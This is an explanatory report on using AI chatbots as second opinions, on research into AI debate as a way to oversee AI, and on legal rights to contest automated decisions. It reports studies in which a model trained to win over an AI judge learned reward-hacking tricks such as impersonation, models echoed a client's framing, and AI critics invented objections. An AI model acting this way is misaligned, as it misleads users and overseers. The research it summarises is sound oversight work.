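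The best evidence on AI as a second opinion comes from tools for professionals. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI that reviewed clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered almost 40,000 visits. Doctors who later reviewed a sample found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between those whose clinicians had the tool and those whose clinicians did not. OpenAI was also evaluating a tool that used its own model.

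Breast screening has the longest tradition of second opinions, since two radiologists read every mammogram in many European programmes. Sweden's MASAI trial, with more than 105,000 women, used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers and to mark suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary double reading, and needed 44% fewer readings. Taib and colleagues found that readers miss more cancers when the AI fails to mark them. The two results are compatible because such failures are much rarer in a screening programme than in their test set, and the AI's successes can outweigh them.

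In both trials, a trained person received the AI's opinion and knew how to use it. Trials that give patients a tool for reviewing advice they have already received are hard to find, and the medical chatbots tested with the public mostly give first opinions. In law, researchers have measured how many false citations an automatic checker catches and have shown that an AI assistant helps reviewers find defects in default judgments, but they did not follow clients with an ongoing dispute in either test. There also seems to be no published trial of a second-opinion tool with ordinary taxpayers. For now, a layperson who uses a second-opinion tool should treat it as a check for particular errors.

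### When the professional uses the same AI

A professional who consults AI may be a less independent check than the client assumes. Ping and colleagues cite a survey at two US academic medical centres in which nearly two thirds of physicians and trainees said they used language models. Manrique and colleagues cite a 2023 UNESCO survey in which 40% of judges, lawyers and other court professionals had used ChatGPT or similar tools for work. Both figures are probably higher now.

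Seeing the AI's answer can make a second opinion much less independent, as it did for the breast-screening readers who saw the AI's marks. The same could happen to a doctor who reads a chatbot's diagnosis before examining the patient, or to an accountant who starts from the client's printout of a chatbot's advice.

A professional who uses AI can still offer more than a second chatbot. A doctor can examine the patient and order a scan, and a lawyer can read the notice itself and look up later cases in a citator. Professionals also know which facts to ask for, and they are usually liable for negligent advice. These advantages help only if the professional uses them instead of passing on an AI's answer as their own.

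A client can find out whether a professional has checked an AI's answer independently by asking what they checked it against. A good reply would be "the lease and the current statute." The client can also ask whether the professional formed a view before consulting AI, since the AI couldn't have shaped that initial view. Neither question is rude, because the client is paying for an independent judgement.

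### Asking without passing on the first answer

A second source also may not be independent if the question repeats the first source's mistake. For example, a tenant whose first chatbot gave the wrong deadline might ask a new one, "I have to be out in three days, so can I get more time?" The question presents the wrong deadline as a fact. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI in legal consultations, found that models adopt a client's version of events and build legal support for it. The answer can then look like a professional opinion even though nobody has checked the assumption behind it.

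The tenant would do better to give the second source the notice itself and a neutral question, such as "What does this notice require, and what happens if I stay?" She shouldn't mention the first chatbot or its answer. She should also start a new conversation with any memory feature switched off, since some chatbots carry over details from earlier chats.

If a user's question reveals her own view, she can ask the model to work out what it would answer if she had assumed the opposite. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found in *SWAY* that teaching models to reason this way almost eliminated the influence of a question's framing, without making them ignore real evidence. Telling a model not to flatter the user helped less and sometimes made the problem worse.

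Once a non-expert has a second answer, she can show a model both answers, without saying where they came from, and ask which fact or rule would explain the difference. She can then look up that fact or rule, whereas asking which answer is better would only give her another opinion to judge.

A professional should also hear the facts before the chatbot's conclusion, unless that conclusion is a warning. If the first source told the man that he might be bleeding, he should say so at once, because a nurse can then ask about the onset straight away, and delaying the second opinion is much riskier than biasing it.

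## Having two AIs argue opposite sides

Two chatbots that agree may share a mistake, so a person can ask them to argue opposite sides instead. One AI could argue that the tenant must be out in three days and another that she may stay. AI researchers have studied this kind of debate since 2018, mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems with more expertise than their own. It could also help someone who has been given advice they can't judge.

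### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic rules for a debate between two AIs. Both receive the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge then picks the AI that gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards each AI only for winning.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, an AI trained by debating another AI will learn to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose any lie.

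In one of the paper's examples, someone asks where to go on holiday. The first AI answers Alaska and the second Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. The first AI then says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement could change the judge's mind, and the debate ends when neither AI can add one that would change it again. The judge decides after hearing the one line of argument that the answer depends on, without a full comparison of the two places.

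Having two AIs argue opposite sides lets a judge settle questions that she couldn't check alone. Suppose one AI says that a shopkeeper's 1,024 receipts add up to $50,000, and the other says they don't. The first must give a total for each half of the pile. The second picks the half whose total it disputes, and the first splits that half again. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single receipt, and the judge only has to check ten small additions and read that receipt. This exposes a false total because, if the two halves add up to it, at least one of their totals must be false as well.

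Irving and colleagues make the same point with prime numbers and connect it to the theory of computation. A judge who can only check a finished proof can settle the problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle those in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger and which includes finding the best move in many long board games. This is only an analogy for a tired tenant judging a debate, because the judge in the theorem is an algorithm that never makes mistakes.

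A debate also can't supply a fact that neither side has. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. If the man with the headache doesn't say that his pain peaked within a minute, both AIs will argue from an incomplete description of his headache.

### One adviser or two

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate, to test whether having an opponent makes a difference. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The researchers make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time.

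*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to asking a chatbot for advice, since in both cases a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer. But a chatbot normally gives the answer that its own processing favours, and current chatbots are wrong far less than half the time. Consultancy therefore makes ordinary chatbot use look less reliable than it is, and debate can outperform consultancy without helping ordinary users much.

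*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a version closer to real life, in which the adviser chose its own answer. The judges, which were weaker AI models, were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen correctly or not. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judges did slightly worse if the choice was right and much better if it was wrong.

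### Early results

In the first experiments, in 2022, reading a debate of one or two turns did not make people significantly more accurate on reading-comprehension questions.

Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debating team and argued about science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. The debaters could reveal short quotations, which software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges' accuracy didn't differ between the two formats, possibly because GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

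A year later, a study with better AI debaters did find that debate helped human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the text from the judges, who chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies.

Kenton and colleagues then ran nine sets of questions with AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but helped little or not at all otherwise. Even with a hidden text, debate was no better than giving the judge the text. This gives the tenant a reason to read the notice and the court's page before she listens to two AIs argue about them.

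### Laypeople judging debates about science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test with laypeople. It analyses 507 human judgments from five experiments on 10 developments in science and technology, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one and said how confident they were. They then read an exchange on the question and chose again.

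Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy experiment, the same model argued for one statement and participants could question it. A third group read a debate on one question, then answered a different question on the same topic.

| | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
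| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Consultancy (80) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Debate, then a related question (89) | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53.1 | 57.1 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant. The starting figure of 41.3% is lower than guessing would produce because the researchers made sure that about half the judges held a false general belief about the topic, and wrote the false statements to fit that belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also believe the false statement that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and then gave up. In fact, it banned them over its territory.

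Dropping that belief and tossing a coin would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50%, more than half of the total gain. But people didn't switch at random. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 moved to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right moved to the wrong one. The debate evidently gave them some useful information.

It still left 39 of the 92 wrong on a question with two possible answers. Among those who started with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

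People who heard only one side changed their minds more often but did not become more accurate, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their confidence still rose by 16 points, compared with 10 after a debate. Someone who feels surer after a long talk with one chatbot may therefore be no more likely to be right. The two groups' final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, could differ by chance in samples of this size, so the evidence for debate comes from the changes within each group.

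It isn't clear that people learned anything they could apply to other questions. The third group scored 58.4% on related questions, which was not significantly better than guessing. A tenant who correctly judges a debate about her notice might be no better at answering a question about her deposit.

Judges who were highly confident after a debate were right more often than judges overall. When Carro and colleagues pooled judges from several of the experiments, 61.3% had the right answer. Just over a quarter of all the pooled judges put their confidence at 85 or more, and 75.0% of that group were right.

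GPT-5.2 answered 84.9% of the questions correctly without debate, so a layperson who accepted its answers would have done far better than the people who judged the debates. Debate makes more sense when a person has a particular reason to doubt the AI, or when no AI has a good record.

Leaving the verdict to another AI isn't safe either. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

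### Several judges instead of one

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might be better than one. If three people are each right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the majority is right is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three jurors judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 65% of the time. But if each has a 45% chance, the majority is right only 43% of the time, so a jury of people who are more often wrong than right does worse than any one of them would alone.

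Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, so that one person at 95 could outvote two at 40, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% was the highest accuracy of any arrangement they tried with people. The result is promising but preliminary, because the researchers formed the groups afterwards from existing answers, and the weighted vote was still wrong in more than a third of groups.

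The weighted vote reached 86.1% in groups where most members had begun with a true general belief, but only 44.4% where most had begun with a false one. If the tenant's two flatmates also assume that a three-day notice means three days, their votes won't add much to hers.

In a separate experiment, small groups read a debate and then discussed the question for three to ten minutes. The discussion didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Friends who help judge a debate should therefore write down their verdicts before they discuss it.

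### COVID-19 claims

The test closest to medical advice is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims such as that home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, using sources the researchers supplied, and the judge could question either copy.

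Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. People with mainstream views were right 15.2 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The consultancy results depend heavily on which side the adviser took. Combining the figures that Rahman and colleagues give for different kinds of session produces this:

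| The single adviser argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 218 | 83.9% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 37.4% |

In 140 of those sessions, the judge started out right and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Only 49.3% of these judges kept the right answer.

These figures also give a rough estimate of when debate works better than a single adviser. If a single adviser is right a share q of the time, and people find it as persuasive as they did here, they will be right in about 37.4% + 46.5% × q of cases. That equals debate's 70.1% when q is about 70%. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, people would be right about 79% of the time, so they would do better listening to it alone. Debate lowers people's accuracy somewhat when the AI is right and raises it a good deal when the AI is wrong, though the gain is probably smaller on questions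 where neither debater knows the answer.

Debate also improved people's sense of how sure to be. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between the probability a person states and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy, in which they heard only one adviser. Someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25, which is better than people did after a consultancy.

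No published experiment seems to have asked laypeople to judge AI debates about real patients' symptoms, legal disputes or tax returns. The COVID-19 claims were general statements that scientific papers could settle, whereas whether a particular man's headache is dangerous depends on facts about him. Disputes about what a tax or tenancy rule says are more like the tested questions, but the effect there could be larger or smaller than in these studies.

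### Arguments too tangled to judge

The receipts example works because the second AI can always say which half is wrong, which isn't possible in many real arguments. Suppose an AI defends a tax scheme with a chain of 100 steps, each of which looks 99% certain. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 37%. An honest opponent can know that the chain probably contains a mistake and still be unable to find it, so the judge has to weigh a detailed argument against a vague complaint. Researchers call such a chain an obfuscated argument.

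The original proposal assumed that the honest side could carry out impossibly long calculations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets out rules under which, in theory, the honest side can win with a manageable amount of work, even if the dishonest side does vastly more.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) then addressed tangled arguments directly. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without finding the flaw. The prover then picks an estimate it considers wrong, and the argument continues about that claim. The guarantee holds only if the main conclusion stays the same when those estimates change slightly, which is a strong condition for a chain of 100 steps.

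These results concern idealised debaters, and users can't assume their chatbot was trained this way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such supervision methods in production.

Some of the simpler remedies come from experiments with people. At OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for ways non-experts could get correct answers from experts. Their paper, *Writeup*, added cross-examination, in which a debater can question its opponent and hold it to its answers.

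Judges' mistakes in the study by Michael and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to add a round of debate before settling on a verdict. In a third of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could respond to the reasoning behind the final choice. One more round takes a chatbot user a minute. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and a more capable AI should miss fewer.

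### Playing on the judge's weaknesses

An AI rewarded for winning arguments may learn what persuades the judge instead of what is true. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports this in an AI trained to convince an AI judge. When the AI argued alone, it learned tricks such as impersonation and announcing that the judge was already convinced. Letting an opponent reply, and then allowing a rebuttal, partly made up for a weak judge. With both, training with a deliberately weakened judge produced almost as much accuracy as training with a standard judge but no rebuttal.

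Human judges have weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates between AIs about which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, professional-sounding jargon, a logical fallacy, or an attempt to anchor the judge on an early piece of information. That side could be defending either the guilty or the innocent suspect.

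The tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The experiment was too small to show which of the four worked. The researchers kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one of six AI models, so typical padding or jargon may have less effect. The opponent could reply in every debate, but that didn't cancel the effect.

Only 30% of participants could identify which side was using a trick. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so spotting the trick may help people discount it.

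Judges were also right more often when the side with the true answer spoke first, 63% of the time compared with 41%. There were only four stories, and the same side always opened within each one, so the gap could have come from some stories being easier than others rather than from speaking order.

Perhaps the most useful finding is that, among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the others, who relied on things such as motive and opportunity, were right 46% of the time. People with better judgment may be more inclined to look for physical evidence, so this doesn't prove that telling people to look for it would help. In a legal question, the closest equivalent to physical evidence is the exact wording of the notice and the statute.

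Rules that make debaters quote their sources are meant to bring out such evidence. Michael and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues all gave debaters texts to quote or cite. In the first two studies, software checked that quotations were genuine. The check stops a debater from inventing a passage but not from choosing a misleading one. In the debates that Khan and colleagues studied, judges most often went wrong because the AI defending the right answer had argued badly, mainly by choosing poor quotations.

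### When one side is plainly right

When two AIs are assigned opposite sides, one of them has to argue for the wrong answer. In the case of the employee's home office, the AI defending the deduction can say that she uses the room regularly and only for work, and that employees could once deduct such costs. Both statements are true, but she still can't take the deduction on her federal return. After the debate she may think the question is open, whereas reading only the IRS's rule would have given her no reason to hesitate.

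In Carro and colleagues' debates, people corrected 35% of their wrong answers but abandoned 11% of their right ones. At those rates, debate improves accuracy only for people who would otherwise be right less than 77% of the time. Suppose a person asks 1,000 questions and would otherwise accept the answers of a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. Debating all of them would correct about 18 of her 50 wrong answers but lead her to abandon about 100 right ones. Debates on one-sided questions should mislead fewer people, because the wrong side has fewer good arguments, but the loss could still exceed the gain.

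Irving and colleagues' original proposal partly addressed this by letting each AI choose what to argue, so both could give the same answer. They also wanted judges to reward an AI that admitted ignorance and could justify it. Most experiments removed that choice because they needed a debater for each answer. A person at home can restore it by letting the AIs concede.

How often someone asks for the other side may also matter. Srinivasan and Thomason found that reasons against an AI's advice helped less when people saw them every time than when they saw them only at moments of high trust in the AI, perhaps because people who always saw them stopped reading them closely. The opposing case is most useful to someone who feels sure of an answer and is about to act on it.

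### Setting up a debate at home

The tenant could run a debate in about half an hour with ordinary chatbots:

1. She writes down the facts, copies out the notice, and notes what she now believes and how sure she is.
2. She opens two new conversations and gives both AIs the same material. She asks one to argue that she must leave by the third day and the other that she may stay. Each gets 150 words and must support every legal claim with the exact words of a statute or official page and a link to it.
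3. She pastes each argument into the other conversation and asks for the most important mistake in it, with evidence. She tells both AIs to concede if they find none.
4. She allows one more round, and another if she has just changed her mind.
5. She asks each AI which rule or fact would settle the question, and looks it up herself.

The AI on the first side will probably quote the notice, which gives the tenant three days to pay or leave. The other AI may reply that the landlord can't remove her without a court order, and the first could answer that she has no right to stay after the three days. Both may be correct, but neither position she assigned quite matches her real question, which is what the landlord can do on the fourth day. According to the court's self-help page, he can file a case, which she can defend.

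The main difference between a real debate and the experiments is that the right answer may be missing from the choices. The researchers always included it as one of the two, but the tenant has to write the choices herself. If the AIs keep agreeing on the facts while reaching opposite conclusions, the question probably needs rewording.

Equal word limits remove the advantage of length, and asking for plain language removes some of the jargon. A non-expert can ignore how certain either AI sounds, because models tend to overestimate their chances in a debate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), they were overconfident about winning even against copies of themselves, when each side's chance had to be exactly 50%.

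She should also be careful with objections, because an AI may make them up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that AI critics did this in 0.8% to 1.7% of cases on one set of reasoning tasks, but in 3.0% to 10.7% on programming problems. Even a real mistake on one side doesn't prove the other side right. If the AI arguing that she may stay cites a repealed statute, she could still have a right to stay on other grounds.

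For the employee, one exchange would probably be enough, since an honest opponent should quickly raise the difference between employees and self-employed people, and she knows which she is. The man with the sudden headache shouldn't stage a debate, because he could be bleeding in the brain and the opposing side would delay him with reasons to stay at home.

Having an AI argue the other side can also help someone prepare for a real dispute. Before the man sends his insurer an appeal over the scan, perhaps one that an AI helped him write, he can ask another AI to argue the insurer's side and point out which of his claims lack supporting documents. He then only has to find those documents, not decide which side won the argument.

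## Legal rights to contest: decisions about a person and advice a person asked for

The man can use an AI to find the weak points in his appeal, but the law where he lives determines whether his insurer has to explain its refusal or let anyone reconsider it. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the US state of Colorado have all passed laws about decisions that computers make or influence. These are the main rights:

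| Right | Who has it, and when | What they can get | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Anyone facing a significant decision that a computer made alone | A human to intervene, a chance to give their view and a chance to contest the decision | Data protection authorities and courts |
| EU data protection law, Article 15 | The same people, on request | Their data and meaningful information about how the system reached the decision | Data protection authorities and courts |
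| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems | An explanation | National AI regulators |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | Anyone facing a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a human to intervene and a chance to contest the decision | The Information Commissioner and courts |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Anyone who loses out through a decision that AI materially influenced, in seven fields | An explanation, correction of wrong data and, within limits, human review | The state attorney general only |

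Every right in the table requires a decision about a person. A chatbot's answer to a person's question isn't such a decision, so none of these rights helps the man, the tenant or the employee against the chatbots that misled them.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. The rules are stricter for health data, which require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

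Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a clerk at the insurer approves each refusal, the insurer can argue that a human made the decision and that Article 22 doesn't apply.

A court case about credit scores made that argument harder. The German agency SCHUFA calculates scores that banks use to decide whom to lend to. After a bank refused a loan to a person known in court papers as OQ, SCHUFA gave OQ only a general outline of its method and said that its clients made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be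 automated individual decisions* points out that the agency, and not just the lender, therefore has to comply with Article 22.

The same reasoning could help someone whose insurer buys its screening tool from another company. If the insurer's clerks accept nearly every recommendation, the recommendation arguably counts as the decision. The argument is less certain when an insurer runs its own tool, because the court was concerned with a gap between one company that knew how the score worked and another that made the formal decision.

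A person also needs to know what to object to. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data, normally free and within a month. For automated decisions, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the SCHUFA ruling did not settle how much information this requires.

The CJEU ruled on how companies must explain automated decisions in a case about a phone contract in Austria. An operator refused a customer the contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It would have cost €10 a month, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge the automated decision". Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of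 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that the company has to describe the procedure and principles it applied, but does not have to hand over the algorithm. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or authority can examine the material in private and decide what the person may see.

The court also suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, which a layperson can use. Suppose the man's hospital recorded his headache but not how fast it came on, and the insurer tells him that its system would have approved the scan for a sudden headache. He then knows which fact to correct and which document to ask the hospital for. This would help him much more than a page about how the system weighs symptoms.

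In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The change would let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would settle a long argument about the word "necessary" in their favour. People would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal. The separate changes to the AI Act that became law in July 2026 did not change Article 22.

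### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision about them and of the main elements of that decision (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of the system, so a company can't avoid it by having an employee sign off each decision.

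Article 86 doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision. An explanation may give someone good grounds to object, but they need another law to make the organisation respond.

It is also doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as credit, employment and public benefits. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it still formally starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

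But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. A company can argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, and that Article 86 therefore applies to no system until then.

Article 86 doesn't cover a system that isn't yet high-risk. Someone asking for an explanation could argue that the system already counts as high-risk because it is on the list, whatever the date of the classification rule, but the amendment's exemption for existing systems would probably still protect the company that uses it. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the new rules start in December 2027, the Act binds the companies that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every system in use today reached the market before then. No court seems to have ruled on this, but people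 probably can't enforce Article 86 before December 2027.

The exemption will matter after that date too. If a bank introduces a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never redesigns it, its customers may never get a right to an explanation under Article 86, though they would still have their rights under the GDPR. Public authorities have to make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030.

Enforcement is also behind schedule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states still haven't appointed the authorities that will supervise AI systems, although the deadline was August 2025.

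### Which decisions Article 86 leaves out

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contains dozens of examples of what Annex III covers. The guidelines aren't binding, and the details could change because the Commission published them for comment in May 2026. But they are the best indication of how regulators will read the annex.

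On the Commission's reading, Annex III includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance, but not AI that checks whether a claim is valid or works out how much to pay, so the man's case falls outside it. Someone whom an insurer refuses to cover could ask for an explanation under Article 86, but someone whose insurer refuses to pay for a scan could not. If a public authority used AI to decide whether the man was eligible for health care, Annex III would include that system.

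Tax authorities are mostly outside too. The European Commission distinguishes their administrative work, such as routine compliance checks, from law enforcement, and doesn't count tax relief as a public benefit. An AI that helps profile suspects in a criminal tax investigation could still qualify.

Medical devices are high-risk, but usually under Annex I, which covers regulated products. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only for systems under Annex III. The high-risk rules for medical devices start in August 2028, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, but patients will still not have that right. Emergency triage systems may be an exception because Annex III lists them by name. The draft guidelines classify a triage system that is also a medical device under the product rules, but do not settle whether patients keep their right to an explanation.

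Even an AI system that handles complaints can fall outside the Annex III list of high-risk uses. The guidelines give the example of a system that manages complaints about decisions on loans or health insurance but doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness. An insurer could use one AI to refuse a claim and another to process the objection, and neither would be high-risk under Annex III.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

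The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions without showing that a contract, law or explicit consent allows it, but they must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and involve a human if asked. Decisions based on health data are still more tightly restricted.

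The new test is whether the decision had "meaningful human involvement". That should stop an organisation from avoiding the rules by having someone just click "approve", though Parliament left the details to regulations and to guidance from the Information Commissioner.

How easily a customer can contest a decision depends heavily on which legal test applies. Suppose an AI recommends that an insurer refuse 1,000 claims, and the insurer's clerks spend a minute on each and overturn five. Under the EU's Article 22, the insurer can say that its clerks decided, and the customer has to show that they only confirmed the AI's choice. In the UK, the dispute would be about whether a minute was enough for a clerk to consider the claim. Colorado's main test would be much easier for the customer to meet, because it requires only that the AI's output played more than a trivial role and affected the outcome.

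### Colorado's definition of human review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the state's 2024 AI law and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. When AI has materially influenced a decision that goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the AI's role in plain language. It must also explain how the person can find out what kinds of data the system used, correct mistakes in that data and ask for human review.

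The law covers education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It doesn't name tax services, and it drops legal services, which the 2024 law included.

Its definition of meaningful human review is unusually demanding. The reviewer must have:

- authority to change the decision
- training in how to conduct the review
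- enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind its output

The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence and must "not default to the system output". The last requirement targets automation bias, but it will be hard to check. If a reviewer upholds 98 of 100 decisions, they may be following the AI blindly, or the AI may have been right 98 times. An organisation could test this by adding some deliberately wrong decisions to those under review, as researchers did with the radiologists who followed false AI suggestions.

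An organisation has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the law doesn't define that phrase. A bank might argue that it is reasonable to review a refused mortgage but not a refused $300 loan. If regulators accept such arguments, people with small claims will lose the right first, even though $300 may matter a great deal to them. The limit doesn't apply to correcting wrong data, but people can correct only facts such as an income or an address, not predictions, scores or opinions.

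Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and until 2030 must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before going to court. Individuals can't sue under this law over a missing explanation or a careless review, but they keep any claims they have under other laws, such as those against discrimination. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little money, the attorney general can hardly pursue many individual complaints.

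### Three cases under these laws

The law's list of fields includes both insurance claims and health care, so the man might expect help from it if he lived in Colorado. But a later section treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to an older state law on algorithms and unfair discrimination. Another exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, which include most health insurers, hospitals and doctors. These are the results for three ordinary cases:

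| | EU | UK | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer refuses to pay for a scan after AI screening | Explanation and human review if no person really made the decision | Much the same | Normally nothing, because the insurer is exempt |
| A doctor follows an AI's wrong suggestion | Access to medical records, but usually no right to have the AI explained | Much the same | A general notice that the provider uses such technology |
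| A chatbot gives a wrong tax answer | A notice that the user is talking to an AI | Nothing under these rules | Nothing |

The man has better rights under ordinary health insurance law. Federal rules let most Americans with private insurance appeal within 180 days and, if the appeal fails, take a dispute about medical necessity to an independent reviewer. Patients don't have to show that an AI was involved, which helps because they often can't tell. Some states also limit the use of AI in the first decision. In California, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

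The AI laws give the doctor's patient little because the doctor formally makes the decision. Treating the decision as the doctor's may overstate the doctor's independence, given how many wrong suggestions the radiologists accepted. But unlike the other two, the patient has a professional who is personally answerable for the result. A patient who sues for negligence has to show that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care and that this harmed them, but doesn't need to know how the AI works. "The computer suggested it" won't usually be a sufficient defence. Such claims are slow and expensive, and they lead to compensation rather than a better diagnosis.

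The employee has the least protection. She chose to claim the deduction, and the chatbot didn't decide anything about her, so she can't hold the company that runs it responsible for a decision. In Europe, she would have a right to know that she was talking to a machine, but someone who opens a chatbot to ask about tax already knows that. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the duty to disclose this took effect on 2 August 2026.

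### Why chatbots fall outside

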